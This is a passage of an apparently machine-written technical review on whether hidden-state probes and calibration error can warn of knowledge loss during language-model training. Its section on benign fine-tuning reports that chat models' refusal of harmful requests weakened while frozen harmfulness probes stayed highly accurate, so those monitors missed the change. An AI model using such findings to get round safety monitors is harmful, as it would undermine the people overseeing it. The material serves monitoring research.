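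| Checkpoint | Probe error, 7B model | Probe error, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (step 10,000 for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the main pretraining stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| After post-training | 0.096 | 0.062 |

Each model's three post-trained versions, saved after SFT, preference training and the final stage, differed in error by no more than 0.002, so the gain from post-training was already present after SFT. In one small reversal, the 7B model's error rose from 0.105 at the end of its second pretraining stage to 0.111 in the released base model. That rise could be noise, and because Wu and Wei recorded neither the models' answers nor their confidence, nobody can tell from these data whether the model had lost any facts.

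In the pairing task, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that both the probe and the output improved greatly at SFT. OLMo-2-7B failed 194 of 400 trials as a base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. The probe's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% at SFT and then levelled off. There was only one checkpoint at the end of each stage, so it is unknown whether the probe or the output improved first during SFT. The correlation between the probe's ranking of the candidates and the model's also rose, from 0.367 to 0.667, so after SFT a monitor could learn less from the probe that was not already in the output.

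Reinforcement learning on its own may change a model's output without changing what a refitted probe can read. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They took school mathematics problems that the model had solved, planted an arithmetic mistake in an early step and let the model continue. They trained probes to detect the mistake from the hidden state at a later number that depended on it. The model's first-try accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 with no clear trend.

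To show that their method could detect changes, Bangera and Gupta trained similar probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but were near chance at the intermediate reasoning steps, where they found little or no effect of training. The main probe's AUROC stayed flat across checkpoints, but it could have changed by as much as accuracy did (0.033) without being detected, because each AUROC had an uncertainty of about ±0.044. Bangera and Gupta did not measure calibration, and their model was improving.

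In these studies, the number of labelled examples affected the probe's performance as much as the model's training did. When Bangera and Gupta increased one of their two groups of examples from about 174 to 208, AUROC rose by roughly 0.10, more than twice the spread across all 13 checkpoints. In Wu and Wei's tests of the 7B base model, a probe trained on 1,000 labels had an error of 0.21 instead of 0.111. A team that refits a probe at each checkpoint has to keep the number of labels fixed, or the effect of having fewer labels will look like lost knowledge.

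### A run in which recall fell

One of Ravulapalli and Chadha's runs does include a decline. They tested public checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model trained by reinforcement learning to write code, with no earlier SFT or preference training. Over 2,400 steps, its accuracy on the pairing task with ten pairs fell from 59.0% to 51.0%, measured on 300 trials per checkpoint. If each checkpoint was tested on different trials, the drop is only about twice its standard error, so the loss is probably real.

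Their paper says in one place that the refitted probe shows no trend while recall falls, but in another it reports a statistically significant decline in the probe's accuracy, from 86.4% to 79.2% (p = 0.012). The accuracy of a probe frozen on the base model fell further, from 86.4% to 71.4%, partly because the probe went out of date.

The two accounts of the refitted probe rest on different numbers of checkpoints. The paper lists five checkpoints for the "no trend" account. The frozen probe fell at every checkpoint in its series, with an exact p-value of 0.0004. This fits a series of seven, because only two of the 5,040 possible orders of seven points rise or fall throughout, and 2/5,040 is about 0.0004. With five points, the p-value could not be lower than 2/120, or about 0.017. The p-value for the refitted probe's decline also fits seven points, not five.

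This difference matters because five points can hardly show a trend. Even if the refitted probe's accuracy had fallen steadily except for one swap between neighbouring checkpoints, the p-value would have been 0.083, above the usual limit of 0.05. The lack of a detected trend over five checkpoints is therefore compatible with the decline over seven. The two analyses may also differ in the number of pairs in the prompt. The refitted probe probably lost some accuracy, and its stability is not established.

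If so, recall fell by 8.0 points and the refitted probe by 7.2. The endpoints and trend tests don't show which began to fall first. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that steering the model with a probe recovered part of the lost accuracy, so some of the missing pairings were still present in its hidden states. They did not record the ECE on this run. Forgetting a pairing from the prompt is also a different failure from forgetting a fact stored in the weights.

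### Removing output confidence from the probe

A probe that tracks the model's errors may only be detecting the model's confidence. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured what a probe adds beyond confidence. The measurement uses the cross-entropy loss on each token of Wikipedia text, so it does not require right-or-wrong labels.

Carmichael first predicted each token's loss from two simple quantities, the model's highest next-token probability and the length of the hidden-state vector. A linear probe then learned to predict from a middle layer whether the actual loss was higher or lower than that prediction. To score the probe, Carmichael used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a further quantity explains in both. For a probe score $s$, loss $\ell$ and a single control $c$, it is

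$$\rho_{s\ell\cdot c}=\frac{\rho_{s\ell}-\rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

Suppose the probe's score correlates at 0.50 with loss and −0.60 with confidence, and loss correlates at −0.70 with confidence. The partial correlation between the score and loss, controlling for confidence, is then (0.50 − 0.42) / 0.57, or 0.14, so most of the probe's apparent success came from information already in the confidence. Carmichael computed the partial correlation on ranks and controlled for both quantities at once.

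For the small model GPT-2, controlling for the model's confidence and the length of its hidden state reduced the probe's correlation with loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, these two controls removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, with a range from 43.8% to 75.8%. Almost all of the reduction came from confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two controls reduced the correlation from 0.650 to 0.240. Adding the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability and summarizes the output better than confidence does, reduced it further to 0.103.

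The remaining signal can disappear during training. Carmichael refitted probes at ten checkpoints of Pythia 1B (16 layers) and Pythia 1.4B (24 layers). The table gives the partial correlation and the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss (lower is better).

| Training step | 1B, partial correlation | 1B, perplexity | 1.4B, partial correlation | 1.4B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
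| 256 | 0.315 | 1,424.9 | 0.297 | 1,660.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 139.4 | 0.314 | 136.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.288 | 62.6 | 0.231 | 61.8 |
| 4,000 | 0.226 | 41.0 | 0.254 | 40.3 |
| 8,000 | 0.242 | 32.3 | 0.156 | 30.4 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 27.8 | 0.123 | 25.4 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 25.1 | 0.113 | 22.5 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 22.9 | 0.214 | 20.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 20.4 | 0.125 | 18.4 |
| 143,000 | 0.246 | 20.6 | 0.106 | 18.4 |

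The signal was clear in both models at the first checkpoint and weak in both at step 16,000. It recovered in the 1B model but ended at 0.106 in the 1.4B model. Carmichael treats values up to 0.15 as too low to distinguish from a failed probe. An alarm set at that level would have gone off for both models at step 16,000, while both were still getting steadily better at predicting text.

This would have been a false alarm about the model's knowledge. The 1.4B model's perplexity fell from 30.4 at step 8,000 to 18.4 at the end, which gives no sign of a general decline, although an average like this cannot exclude the loss of a few individual facts. The alarm would have been a correct warning about the probe, which was much less useful at the end than at step 1,000 for catching errors that the model's confidence conceals. When Carmichael also removed whatever a small network could predict from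 the final layer, the 1.4B model's correlation fell from 0.113 at step 1,000 to 0.003.

Even a healthy signal was of modest practical use. On GPT-2, Carmichael used the probe and the model's confidence to flag 10% of tokens each, and counted tokens with above-median loss as errors. The probe caught 10.8% of all errors that confidence missed, compared with 8.1% expected from a random ranking. On fluent false answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the probes of three larger models had AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.568. The signal evidently has little to do with whether a confident factual claim is true.

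Carmichael attributes the difference between the two Pythia models to their architecture. Two other Pythia runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, the units that let a model draw on earlier tokens, also ended near 0.10, while the six runs with other shapes ended between 0.21 and 0.38. But no Pythia model has 24 layers without 16 heads, or 16 heads without 24 layers, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. Outside the Pythia family, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers and 32 heads but scored 0.313 and 0.093, so the training recipe must matter too.

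The changes during training are less certain than the final result. Carmichael followed only one training run of each model, and the paper's small error ranges cover only different random starts of the probe. The 1.4B model's values at three successive checkpoints were 0.113, 0.214 and 0.125, a swing almost as large as the final gap between the two models. The best layer for the probe also changed, from 17 to 10 and back to 17. The results also depend heavily on the choice of text. Probes trained on general web text failed on most models, including several whose signal was strong on Wikipedia.

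The control itself can produce a decline. If a model's confidence became a better guide to which tokens it would get wrong, the probe would add less even if the hidden states held as much information as before. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the raw correlation was also low in Pythia 410M, a smaller model with the same number of layers and heads (0.175, compared with 0.514 for GPT-2). Carmichael did not measure ECE at any checkpoint, so these runs cannot show whether calibration changed before the probe, after it or not at all.

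### Calibration error followed within a run

The most detailed record of ECE comes from a failed training attempt. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA questions by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and calibrated verbalized confidence. They recorded accuracy and calibration over 437 steps. During one stretch, accuracy fell by 12 points and then recovered.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
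|---|---|---|---|---|
| 215–257 | 0.809 | 0.930 | 0.121 | 0.704 |
| 258–300 | 0.760 | 0.918 | 0.157 | 0.748 |
| 301–343 | 0.741 | 0.919 | 0.178 | 0.711 |
| 344–386 | 0.688 | 0.910 | 0.222 | 0.689 |
| 387–429 | 0.787 | 0.922 | 0.135 | 0.744 |

In every row, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy to within 0.001. Confidence hardly moved, so the ECE rose when accuracy fell and fell when accuracy rose. It added almost no information beyond accuracy and, measured about every 43 steps, rose no earlier than accuracy fell. The AUROC gave no warning either. It rose to 0.748 when accuracy first fell, and at the lowest accuracy it was 0.689, within its range before the decline (0.667 to 0.704).

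Forgetting may not have caused the dip in accuracy, because each window covers different questions. But with roughly 860 questions per window, chance differences in difficulty would normally shift accuracy by only one or two points. The recovery is also less certain because Xi and colleagues could score about 40% fewer responses in the last window shown. Whatever caused the dip, stated confidence barely changed.

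A model's confidence can also change early without signalling a loss of knowledge. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics by reinforcement learning, its average confidence on a competition test rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, leaving it almost equally sure of every answer. Their calibration measure, which counts only overconfidence, worsened from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy improved. A monitor watching either average confidence or calibration would have raised a false alarm. Neither study applied a probe to the checkpoints.

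### Evidence from the same checkpoints

Sarfati and colleagues measured the ECE of both a probe and verbalized confidence, but only on finished models. The closest record of both signals over time comes from combining separate studies of Pythia 1.4B. Zhu and colleagues found that, over the span of training Carmichael covered, the model's ECE on ordinary text dropped early and then stayed low. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests, a probe for pairings in the prompt improved throughout pretraining. Over the same period, Carmichael's probe for errors that confidence doesn't reveal lost about two thirds of its signal.

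These measurements used different texts and tasks, and possibly different versions of the model, since Pythia's developers released one trained on the full data and another trained on data with duplicates removed. They suggest that ECE can stay low and steady while one probe improves and another fails. They cannot show which signal would warn earlier of lost knowledge, because the model's general performance improved and none of the three studies identified a loss.

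Two public sets of checkpoints contain a decline that researchers could use for a direct test. One is the Olmo 3 run on code, where recall of pairings fell by eight points. The other is Pythia 410M on logical deduction, where the score fell to 4%, though probably not from forgetting alone. These puzzles usually offer three to seven options, so guessing should succeed at least 14% of the time. A score as low as 4% suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form.

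Such a test need not take much compute. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes probing 37 early checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, saved every 1,000 steps, and 20 checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 model. Its main experiments took about six hours in total on an Apple graphics processor. Recording the model's token confidence on the same questions would add little time, because the same pass through the model produces both the hidden states and the logits.

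## Experiments that damage a model on purpose

With released checkpoints, researchers can usually only guess why a model got worse. If they damage the model themselves, they know what they changed and when, and can test whether a probe would have warned them. Only three of the experiments below trained a probe, and none compared it with the expected calibration error (ECE). The others are still useful for monitoring because they show which part of the model failed and whether the lost facts were recoverable.

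### Random answers, accurate probe

A simple way to damage a model's skill is to train it on random answers. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, did this with Llama 2 7B on 21 sets of multiple-choice questions, with each question cut down to two options. For each set, they first fine-tuned the model on the right answers to up to 1,000 questions. They then trained it on the same questions but picked new random answers in every pass, so it had no fixed answers to memorize.

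How far the damage spread to new questions varied widely. Accuracy on held-out questions ended at 50%, the level of guessing, for the reading-comprehension set BoolQ and the science set ARC-Challenge, but was still 86% for the easier science questions of ARC-Easy. Random answers to science questions could even leave the model's other science answers intact while ruining its ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another (entailment).

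After each stage, Zhang and colleagues refitted a linear probe to classify proposed answers as right or wrong from the hidden state. Its accuracy hardly changed, even on tasks where the model's own answers had dropped to chance, so it would have given no warning. The design made this outcome likely. The probe was trained on fresh labels at every stage and may have partly relearned the task. It also read the fifth layer from the end, so damage in the last four layers could not affect it. Each run stopped as soon as test accuracy fell below 50%, so the models received little more damage than it took to reach that point.

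Calibration error might also have given no warning. When the two options are equally likely to be the training answer, cross-entropy is lowest if the model gives each a probability of 0.5. A model that did this on new questions would be right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, so its ECE would be zero. Its average confidence would have fallen to 0.5, so a team tracking it might have noticed the drop. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the ECE, so this is only what the theory suggests.

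### The same kind of probe at two tokens

A much larger study, of behaviour rather than factual knowledge, shows how much a frozen probe's results depend on where it reads the model. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, which can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. They trained linear probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. In 40 of the runs, they also applied the probes after 25, 50 and 100 of the 200 training steps. Refusal had weakened by the end of 22 of these 40 runs, meaning that the model complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than before.

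Probes at the last token of the request gave no warning that refusals were weakening. Their AUROC was at least 0.9987 at every checkpoint of all 40 runs, including the 22 that ended with weaker refusals. This test was easy because the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On requests from sources they had not been trained on, the probes were less accurate to begin with and became somewhat worse at separating harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning.

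Cao and colleagues found a clear change at another position, the last token of the chat template. The template is the text that the chat format inserts around a request, and its last token comes immediately before the answer. The AUROC stayed high here as well, at 0.981 or more in every finished model, but the harmful and harmless groups moved much closer together. Cao and colleagues measured this with $d'$, the difference between the two groups' mean scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. If both groups have bell-shaped scores with equal spread, then

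$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A fall in $d'$ from 8 to 3 would lower the AUROC only from 1.000 to 0.983. An alarm based on AUROC could therefore miss the loss of more than half the separation.

The table gives medians for the 22 runs that weakened refusal and the 18 that kept it.

| Training step | Share of original $d'$ left, refusal weakened | Share of original $d'$ left, refusal kept | Rise in harmful compliance, refusal weakened |
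|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 25 | 50% | 84% | 9 points |
| 50 | 46% | 85% | 18 points |
| 100 | 46% | 84% | 20 points |
| 200 | 45% | 83% | 22 points |

After 25 steps, separation had completed about nine tenths of its final fall, and compliance about two fifths of its final rise. This experiment comes closer to an early warning than any other in this section. It doesn't give a lead time, because both measures had already moved by the first reading, when the median rise in compliance was 9 points, almost at the 10-point threshold. The reading at step 25 was more useful as a forecast. In seven of the eight models, every run that ended with weakened refusal already had less separation at that step than every run of the same model that kept its refusal.

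Turning this into an alarm would take some care, because the separation also fell in the healthy runs. A frozen probe for request length, which has nothing to do with harm, lost separation at this token too, so fine-tuning evidently changes the hidden state there in general. The right threshold also differs between models. Among the finished LoRA models, versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusal kept 57% to 76% of their separation, while one Gemma version that had kept its refusals kept only 42% of its separation. A team would need reference runs of its own model to know what is normal. Part of the fall also came from the frozen probe going out of date, since a refitted one lost less.

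It is an open question whether factual recall behaves the same way. If it does, a probe at the end of a question might stay accurate while a probe just before the answer becomes less accurate, so a team monitoring factual recall would have reason to probe both positions.

### A loss in the output layer

Hidden-state probes cannot detect damage to the output layer. This layer stores a vector for each token, called its output embedding, and multiplies it with the hidden state to get the token's logit. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting in their experiments to these vectors, especially those of tokens that rarely appear in the new training data.

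The researchers trained several models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and code. For Pythia 1.4B, the loss rose by 0.47, which multiplies perplexity by 1.6. They then repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at its original values. If freezing a group reduces forgetting, changes to those weights were necessary for some of the forgetting. To make the comparison fair, they froze the same number of weights in each part of the model, always choosing those with the smallest typical gradients. The table shows how much of the forgetting each freeze prevented.

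| Model | Output embeddings frozen | Input embeddings frozen | Other weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 31.4% | 2.6% | 11.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.7% | −0.5% | 0.4% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 37.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 31.3% | −1.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51.0% | shared with output | 12.3% |

Freezing these output embeddings did not stop the models from learning Korean. In a sixth model, Pythia 160M, freezing them reduced forgetting at a lower learning rate, but not at the rate that was best for Korean, because the whole model collapsed at that rate.

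The cause lies in the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to a token's output embedding $w_t$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=\bigl(p_t-\mathbf{1}[t=y]\bigr)\,h$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$, and $y$ is the token that came next. $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 if $t$ is that token and 0 otherwise. Training moves $w_t$ against the gradient, which raises the token's logit when the token occurs and lowers it when another token does. Training on the Korean text can therefore only lower the logit of a token that never occurs in it.

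These pushes are tiny, but Adam, the usual optimizer, enlarges them. It divides the running average of a weight's gradient, $m$, by the gradient's typical size, $\sqrt{v}$, plus a small constant $\epsilon$:

$$\text{step}=\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a steady gradient of $10^{-7}$ and the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, the step is 91% of the learning rate, almost as large as for a gradient a thousand times bigger. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ cuts it to 0.1%. When Han and colleagues made this change for the output layer alone, forgetting fell by 39% to 68% in seven models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

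Moving only the output embeddings would leave every probe score unchanged, because a model applies them after computing its hidden states. Token confidence depends on the logits, so it could rise or fall. In the actual runs, the rest of the model changed as well, and about half or more of the forgetting remained when the output embeddings were frozen. That remaining forgetting might have changed probe scores, but Han and colleagues did not train a probe. Qwen2.5 0.5B, however, uses the same vectors for input and output, so moving them also changes the hidden states of any prompt that contains those tokens.

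Where the loss occurs depends on the new data. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned the two larger Pythia models on Alpaca, whose English instructions use familiar words, freezing the output embeddings reduced forgetting by less than 3%. Freezing the feed-forward blocks, which sit inside the model's layers, reduced it by 28% in one model and 40% in the other. Ordinary English post-training resembles this case more than the Korean one, so a probe has a better chance of responding to the loss.

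### Lost access and lost information

Palit and colleagues made a small transformer's recall of old facts collapse, and suppression rather than erasure explains most of the loss. At the low point, the model recalled 12% of the old facts, but for 86% of all the old facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in the same half of the vocabulary.

Palit and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. They tracked 422 real-world facts, 87% of which the model recalled correctly, and fine-tuned it on new facts only. In one set of runs, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. In another, they were about real products and their manufacturers. To find out whether the old facts were still in the weights, they computed the change fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and subtracted the largest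 single component of that change, its top singular direction. This component typically made up only about 15% of the change's squared size.

| New facts | Training step | Recall of old facts | Recall after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Subtracting a random component of the same size changed nothing. The edit involved no training on the old facts, so the facts it restored must have still been in the weights. At step 400, the edit recovered about two thirds of the lost recall in the runs on invented people and three quarters in the runs on real products. The remaining facts may be gone, or this edit may just be unable to restore them.

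The runs on real products show that an accuracy curve can mislead. Most of the loss of old facts was reversible, even though recall of them kept falling and never recovered during training, as it would if the model were erasing them. The edit did more than rewind the training. When the edited model recalled 34% of the new facts, it recalled 88% of the old ones, whereas the unedited model recalled only 73% of the old facts when it first reached 34% on the new ones. But the edit also removed much of what the model had just learned, so it is better suited to diagnosis than to repair.

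Accuracy was misleading at the start of these runs as well. Recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93% in the first 25 to 30 steps, then collapsed. Recall rose because fine-tuning had made the model more likely to give an answer of the expected kind, so it now answered correctly where the right answer already ranked first among the possible answers.

Palit and colleagues did not train a probe, but the common shift that they found in the hidden states of old facts suggests what one would have shown. If every hidden state $h$ moves by the same vector $c$, the score of a frozen linear probe, before its conversion to a probability, becomes

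$$w\cdot(h+c)+b=(w\cdot h+b)+w\cdot c$$

Every score changes by the same amount, $w\cdot c$, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. A monitor that tracks the average score might raise an alarm, and one with a fixed threshold might start to misclassify examples. In practice the shift isn't perfectly uniform, and the slower changes to individual facts should gradually lower the AUROC too.

Han and colleagues had much less success with a repair after training. They removed the shared part of the drift from the output embeddings of tokens absent from the Korean text, but this reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. They explain that other changes to the same embeddings had partly compensated for the drift, so removing the drift alone did little good. Their edit was different, and they measured loss on general text instead of recall of particular facts. Still, the result means that a failed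 repair does not prove the information is gone.

Models that have run out of storage capacity give better evidence of real overwriting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. They pretrained two models of this size on mostly English text, one with 17,000 tokens per parameter and the other with 20. Then they fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing each model's predictions on text it had generated.

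The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. With a weak penalty, the heavily trained model learned Spanish but forgot English, and with a strong one it kept its English but learned little Spanish. It was probably overwriting what it had, because the penalty should have let it keep both languages if it could have stored the new material elsewhere. Marek and colleagues measured loss, did not test individual facts, and did not use a probe. A model filled to capacity would be a good place to test a correct-answer probe, because such a model probably does lose knowledge when it learns something new.

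The same penalty nearly eliminated forgetting when they taught Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Without it, accuracy fell on three tests of science and general knowledge. The fall was therefore avoidable, but the result doesn't show whether training without the penalty erased the knowledge or only hid it.

### Predicting a loss from the training data

The new training data can give a warning before training begins. Han and colleagues measured the share of tokens in the old kinds of text that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia 410M, this share was 34% when the new data were mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. After training, the loss on the old text had risen by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The order was the same in two other models. The share ranks datasets for a given model but does not predict how much the loss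 will rise, and the learning rate varied between runs.

For an individual fact, the best predictor of loss may be whether the new data repeat it. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of terms and identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological terms ("nucleus", for example, is GO:0005634). Before fine-tuning, the model got 43 of the tested pairs right, 22 of them in the training set and 21 outside it. Over 20 passes through the data, it got 24 of those 43 wrong at least once.

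They analysed these losses with a method from medical statistics that estimates a hazard, the rate at which pairs that are still right become wrong. Training on a pair cut its hazard by 90% (confidence interval 68% to 97%). There are few cases, and a pair that went wrong once and then recovered counts as lost, but the effect is large enough to be convincing.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also tested whether "latent knowledge" protected a pair from being lost. They measured it by sampling 50 answers from the original model, not with a hidden-state probe, and counted knowledge as latent if at least one answer was right. Latent knowledge strongly predicted which new pairs the model would learn, but not which known pairs it would lose. The estimated hazard ratio for loss was 0.86, where 1 means no effect, but the interval ran from 0.16 to 4.65, which is too wide to rule out a strong effect in either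 direction. The measure was also poorly suited to predicting loss, because a model whose most likely answer is the right identifier will usually produce it at least once in 50 tries, so known pairs hardly differ on it.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar link between confidence and forgetting. The model was somewhat more likely to forget tasks on which it had been less confident in the right answers, but within a task, its confidence on a question did not predict whether it would forget that question. When they later retrained the damaged model on the right answers, it tended to relearn first the questions it had forgotten last, but the order of relearning is known only after the damage. The confidence results concern the level of confidence before the damage, so they do not rule out that a fall in confidence during training would give a warning.

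### How much ordinary post-training forgets

Many of these experiments cause larger losses than a model would normally have. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with the versions they were trained from, using 12 public benchmarks. For each question, the study recorded whether the model was right before the training and wrong after it. Average accuracy hides such losses, because a model that forgets 10% of the answers and gains another 10% has the same score as before.

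A lucky guess that later turns into a wrong answer also looks like forgetting, so they subtract the amount expected from guessing. With $k$ options per question, accuracy $a_0$ before training and $a_1$ after, and $F$ for the share of questions that went from right to wrong, the corrected figure is

$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\!\left(F-\frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1),\;0\right)$$

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and the model gains no new answers, $F$ is 10% and the correction is 2 points, which leaves 8%. The paper's own version of this example gives about 6%, which does not follow from its formula. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Harmon and colleagues also used sampling, and the correction does not remove the randomness this introduces. A model that gets a question right half the time will go from right to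 wrong in a quarter of such comparisons, even if it hasn't changed.

Harmon and colleagues describe the forgetting from instruction tuning as low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Reasoning training that started from a base model gave similar results. Larger models generally forgot less. They also cite earlier findings of a loss of about 2% on MMLU from SFT followed by DPO, and about 10% from fine-tuning on one task after another. A monitor for ordinary post-training therefore has to detect losses of a few points, which are much smaller than the drop from 87% to 28% that Palit and colleagues produced.

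Some of these apparent losses of knowledge are only changes in how the model formats its answers. When Harmon and colleagues read individual outputs, they found that models specialized in code sometimes put their answer inside a program, or replied with a number when the test required a letter. The test then counted a fact as forgotten although the model had stated it.

### A probe that responds to damage

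Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, built a probe that did detect damage, though it underestimated its severity. This own-answer probe predicts from the prompt alone how often the model will answer correctly. It is a small transformer rather than a linear probe, and it runs alongside the main model. It takes in hidden states from all 32 layers, so it can respond to damage that a probe on a middle layer would miss. On a checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B from step 800,000, its AUROC averaged 0.789 over six benchmarks, compared with 0.581 for linear probes. Only one of the six, MMLU, is mainly a test of knowledge. The others cover mathematics, code and reasoning.

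To imitate a failed training run, they added random noise to every weight of this checkpoint. The noise was a tenth as large as the typical weight at level 0.1 and a fifth as large at level 0.2. The "predicted score" below is the probe's average output over all test questions. The last column is for a probe trained on the undamaged checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Actual score | Predicted score | AUROC of the probe |
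|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| Noise at level 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.776 |
| Noise at level 0.2 | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.760 |

The predicted score fell both times, but only about 30% as much as the actual score. The milder damage lowered the actual score by 3.9 points, which is within the range of ordinary forgetting, and the predicted score by 1.2. Even after this drop, the prediction was higher than the undamaged model's actual score. The probe's output is therefore useful only when compared with its earlier values, and a team would need to know how much it varies between healthy checkpoints before treating a one-point fall as a warning.

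The AUROC would have been a worse alarm. Liu and colleagues applied the same probe to later checkpoints of the healthy training run and got AUROCs between 0.768 and 0.773, lower than after the milder damage. An alarm sensitive enough to catch that damage would therefore have gone off during normal training. Also, a working own-answer probe should maintain its AUROC as the model's answers get worse.

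Liu and colleagues call the probe a warning signal, but their test can't show whether it would detect damage before the model's answers got worse. They added the noise in a single step, so the answers and the hidden states changed together. Noise in every weight is also easier to detect than the loss of particular facts, which may leave most of the hidden states unchanged.

The probe's practical advantage is speed. Once trained, it took about 3 minutes to evaluate a checkpoint, while generating and marking the answers took about 47. A team that runs the full test every 5,000 steps could instead run the probe about every 320 steps with the same machine time. The team might then notice a loss thousands of steps sooner, even if the hidden states changed no earlier than the answers.

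## When a falling probe score means an outdated probe

The score of a frozen probe run at every checkpoint will eventually fall. The model may have lost the information the probe was trained to detect, or training may only have moved it to a direction in the hidden state that the probe doesn't use.

In a simplified example, hidden states consist of only two numbers. In the original model, true statements scatter around the point (1, 0) and false statements around (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best linear probe ignores the second number and calls a statement true if the first is positive. Training then rotates both groups by 90 degrees, so their centres move to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The groups are as far apart as before, so a probe refitted to use the second number separates them equally well. The original probe still uses the first number, which now has the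 same average in both groups, so it does no better than chance.

Turning the groups by an angle $\theta$ leaves the frozen probe with $\cos\theta$ of the original separation:

| Change to the hidden states | AUROC, frozen probe | Accuracy, frozen probe | AUROC, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 84% | 0.92 |
| Turned by 30 degrees | 0.89 | 81% | 0.92 |
| Turned by 60 degrees | 0.76 | 69% | 0.92 |
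| Turned by 90 degrees | 0.50 | 50% | 0.92 |
| Both groups shifted by 2 along the first axis | 0.92 | 58% | 0.92 |
| Groups half as far apart | 0.76 | 69% | 0.76 |

A frozen probe scores exactly the same whether the direction separating the groups of hidden states turns by 60 degrees or the distance between the groups halves. Halving the distance loses information but the turn does not, and distinguishing the two requires refitting the probe.

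### How often frozen probes go out of date

Duan measured this on two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes detected four properties of a prompt: whether it was harmful, whether the stakes were high, whether it contained personal information, and whether it was truly unsafe or only sounded so. Each property had up to 1,000 labelled prompts, with 70% used for training. Duan trained five probes on different subsamples at each of six layers, from 4 to 24. Each probe used the hidden state at the prompt's last token.

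Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and applied the probes unchanged. Five updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, on safety behaviour and on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more merged those adapters into the model's weights. The last, QLoRA, was a safety adapter trained on top of a quantized model. Gemma lacked three of the quantized versions, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations, or cells.

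| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
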